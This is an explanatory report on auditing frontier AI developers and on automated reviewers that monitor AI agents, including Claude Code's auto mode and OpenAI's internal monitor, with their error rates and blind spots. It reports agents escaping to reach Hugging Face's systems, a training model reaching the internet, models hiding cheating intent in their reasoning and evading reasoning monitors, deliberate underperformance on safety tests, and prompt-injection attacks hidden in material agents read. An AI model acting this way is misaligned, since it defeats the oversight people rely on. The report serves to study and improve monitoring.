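Amodei wanted more than voluntary access even before the July attack. In a June essay, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic had already supported several state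 bills, including Illinois's SB 315.

SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Compulsory audits would fix the greatest weakness of the embedded teams, which is that a company can stop inviting them. But a developer would still have influence over its auditor if it could hire and replace that auditor itself.

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm their systems caused. The attorney general, an elected official, could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that had lost its independence from the industry. But developers could still have sought out the most lenient certifier, and the attorney general would have needed to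 compare the certifiers' results to notice.

AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, and its 2025 version would also have let people report auditors for misconduct. A register makes it harder for a discredited firm to start again under another name, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

The federal government has so far relied on a promise from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Anthropic says they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), though President Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds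 that plausible. If he is right, a company can satisfy the accord with assessors it picked and terms it negotiated, which is much less than Altman promised two weeks before signing it.

### One audit a year, a new model every two months

Annual audits suit company accounts, which cover a financial year, but AI developers can release major models more often than once a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was out by July 24, 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's score on a reasoning test. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). At one major release every two months, a developer would release six models between annual audits, and a dangerous one could be in use for most of a year before an auditor examined it.

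An annual audit makes more sense for the company's procedures than for its models. A new release should not normally change whether alerts reach someone with the authority to stop a test, or whether employees can raise concerns safely. But procedures may also change quickly. The three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring assessed the system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. Part of the summary was out of date by the time the public read it in October.

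The law could combine a yearly audit of procedures with shorter checks after important events, such as a serious incident or a model reaching a new level of dangerous capability. The July investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication. A similar check could fit between releases two months apart if the evaluators already had computers, clearances and some knowledge of the company. The embedded teams could be very useful for these checks because they would not have to learn how the company works during an emergency.

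### Auditors who depend on their clients

Supporters of regular audits can point out that audits have already improved with repetition. METR's reports improved with each visit to OpenAI, and it had better terms at Anthropic in October than in its earlier pilots. Steady demand for audits would also give specialists a career outside the large developers. Staff who expect an outsider to read their incident reports may write them more carefully and act on them sooner.

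The case against outside auditors is that a company that pays its auditor tends to get the audit it wants. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so Andersen would have put both sums at risk by upsetting Enron. Enron collapsed the following year amid accounting fraud. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect the auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits. An AI evaluator that also helps a developer improve its models, as Goodfire will do at OpenAI, has some of the same conflict of interest.

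Better evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

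The researchers changed the audit system for a randomly chosen subset of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants they inspected reduced their pollution. So audits can deter pollution, but apparently only when the auditors tell the truth. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

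AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public agency could assign the auditors. Assigning them at random would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because so few organisations can do the work. Four of them already work for OpenAI, and METR also works for Anthropic. Repeating a measurement to check an auditor's work is also harder for a model's tendency to deceive than for a smokestack's emissions.

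An agency could check auditors repeatedly by having a second team re-examine part of each audit or by planting faults with the help of a company's security staff. Auditors who found none of the planted faults could lose their next assignment. Because the agency would assign the auditors, a company could not reward them for missing the faults.

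## AI systems that review other AI systems

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had AI agents read most of the transcripts because people would have needed decades to do it. Companies that use agents face the same problem every day, and many now have another AI system do the first check, which is often the only one. An automated reviewer can examine every action within seconds or minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks, and someone has to measure how often that happens.

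### More code than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before merging it into the main code. AI has made this review harder. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to check more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a programmer better than they are.

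*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company attributed about 90% of the pull requests in that final month to AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

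| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The reviewers were doing at least as much work as before. If the early shares hold for early 2025, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests then and did not review 11. A year later, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 the year before. People commented on about 65 of those 310 and did not review about 99.

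Even so, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Neither figure shows that the automated reviewers did as well as people. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because careless reviewers merge more. Reversals are better evidence, since they come after the review, but developers reverse only the faults they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, and that slower damage remains possible. Perhaps the comments that people stopped writing had never prevented many reversals, in which case the reversal rate is a poor test of both human and automated review.

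When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other code of the same size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged slightly faster on average than people's, possibly because agents got narrower tasks. Both studies found that AI-written code generally received more comments.

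Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on code without detectable AI involvement. A reviewer with a long queue may hurry through all of it, including the work of human colleagues.

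### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Agents also run commands, send data and delete files, and a person who reviews their work the next day may be too late. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore used to ask the user before most such actions. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

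Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, and neither does a low override rate. To test users' attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

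The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with auto mode alone, but it would have interrupted everyone dozens of times. For a user who approves requests without reading them, the automated reviewer is better.

It is less clear that auto mode does better than a careful user. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model judged the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent is making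 high-stakes changes to live systems.

### From an action to an alarm

Auto mode first applies fixed rules, which let Claude Code read and search files, since this changes nothing, and edit files within the user's project, where the user can usually undo the change. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.

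Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of the code, and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server. The reviewer should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

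Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations of its actions from auto mode's reviewer so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving a bad action. In tests, a reviewer that received the agent's messages and the results of its actions performed worse.

OpenAI's internal monitoring system first uses detectors to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a reviewing model then examines the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to review it. The system covers all the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing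 needed to run the monitored models.

In September, a model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is very fast for human oversight, but an agent can do a lot in 18 minutes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers using its models, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. Auto mode checks each action before it runs, which prevents more harm but makes the agent wait.

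### How many people the alarms need

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real actions that had gone too far, and 1,000 simulated attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

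The second check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stopped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

These rates largely determine how many people a company would need to examine every alarm. Suppose a million actions a day reach the reviewer, 100 of them dangerous, and a person needs five minutes per alarm. The quick check alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms, which would take some 7,100 hours to examine, a day's work for about 1,000 people. Using both checks would reduce the false alarms to 4,000, a day's work for about 48 people, but would miss 17 dangerous actions instead of about seven.

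Only about one in 49 of the alarms those 48 people read would be real. People often miss rare targets, as the experiment with cluttered images showed, so they would probably miss some of the real alarms. Anthropic avoids most of this work by returning the block to the agent, which usually finds another way. OpenAI says its most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, but did not give staff numbers when it described the system in August.

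False alarms also affect customers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its monitor might pause legitimate work and that users might have to review the action before the task could continue. This brings back the permission request, though much less often. Users may take a rare request more seriously than their fiftieth of the day, but if nearly all the pauses are false alarms, they may learn to click through those too.

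### When both systems make the same mistake

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer that misses 10% of errors leaves 10 uncorrected, while one with the same blind spots as the system might leave 60. Adding a second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about one error gets past both, but a copy of the first reviewer would miss the same ten.

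*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models agree would not work, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The study instead uses a measure of the form

similarity = (A − E)/(1 − E)

where A is how often the models agree and E is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also takes account of how probable each model considers each answer.)

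The researchers then had models grade other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded 38 models on about 8,700 answers each. Judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the trend is a bad sign for companies that hope more capable reviewers will solve the problem.

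Auto mode has one Claude model check another. The reviewer has different instructions and gets less information than the agent, which may prevent some shared errors. However, similar training may have given both models the same weaknesses. A model from another developer would probably be a more independent reviewer, but the company would have to share its code and data with a competitor or run a weaker model that anyone can download.

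People and AI can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, or 15%, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, on average. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

Companies often use a smaller model as the reviewer because it is cheaper, or an older one because they know it better. Researchers call attempts to have a weaker judge supervise a stronger system "scalable oversight". In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treat it as a contest between the two and rate them like chess players, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

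Engels and colleagues consider a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If a chain has five checks and each works 90% of the time, the chain works only 59% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding a deliberate flaw in code. Real overseers have some advantages that a game may leave out, such as the ability to cut off the other system's access. Still, the estimates suggest that a company should know how far its monitor lags behind the model it watches.

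A person who judges a stronger model with that model's help is in a similar position. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise and let them discuss each one with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall, perhaps because it also made them doubt some correct answers.

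In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. An overseer who checks a claim by searching for support will often find some, and may end up more confident in a false claim.

Earlier results had been more encouraging, because people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that this was probably partly because people answered the questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. This approach only works when people know the answers to questions the model gets wrong, and there are fewer such questions as models improve. GPT-4 is now an old model, but people have even more reason to defer to a better one.

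### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

In early 2025 OpenAI found that models planning to cheat on a task often said so plainly in their written reasoning, where another model could detect it. When the company trained a model not to write such thoughts, the model continued to cheat but hid its intention. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mainly in tests where it was told to hide. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it took the trend seriously and needed ways to check models without relying on their reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was "very valid" to worry that models might learn to evade or disable monitors completely (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

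Some outside experts worry more about where the industry is heading, Fortune (2026) reports. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its work internally before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests. He doubts that reading a model's reasoning will remain useful for long in the cases that matter most.

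Monitors can still check a model's actions when its reasoning hides its intentions. Auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning, so hiding intentions there helps a model only if the action itself looks harmless. But an agent that deliberately performs badly on a safety test takes no forbidden action, and if its reasoning doesn't reveal its intent, a monitor has little to detect. Developers may have to rely on detectors of the model's internal activity in such cases.

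### Checking the monitor

Planted errors can test automated reviewers as well as human ones. Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic improved the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks provide more convincing evidence, because a company can easily adjust a reviewer to catch attacks the company has already studied.

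OpenAI tested its expanded monitor on its own incident by replaying the records of the July attack. The monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, which would have left ample time to stop them. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI had expanded the monitor after the attack and knew what it was looking for, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic among the company's checks.

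A perfect score may be weak evidence that the monitor works. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attacks ten times each, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would exclude a success rate above about 0.4%. But repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one, and 72 attempts would exclude only a rate above about 4%. Anthropic's latest models also resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without auto mode, so the monitor had few attacks to catch in this test.

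People cannot plant kinds of errors they have not foreseen, so they also need to read some of the actions that the monitor let through. A purely random sample would be inefficient. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, an auditor would have to read about 10,000 actions to expect to find a dangerous one, and the monitor would already have blocked most of the dangerous actions found this way.

Auditors could find the same number of missed dangerous actions with far less reading if they started with actions that failed auto mode's quick check and then passed the second one. In Anthropic's figures, about three-fifths of the dangerous actions that auto mode missed took that path, compared with only about 8% of harmless actions. Auditors could also review a smaller random sample of the rest to look for dangers that neither check recognised.

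Auditors, like other reviewers, should decide before they see the monitor's explanation. If they use another AI system to help with the reading, someone must test that system with planted errors too.
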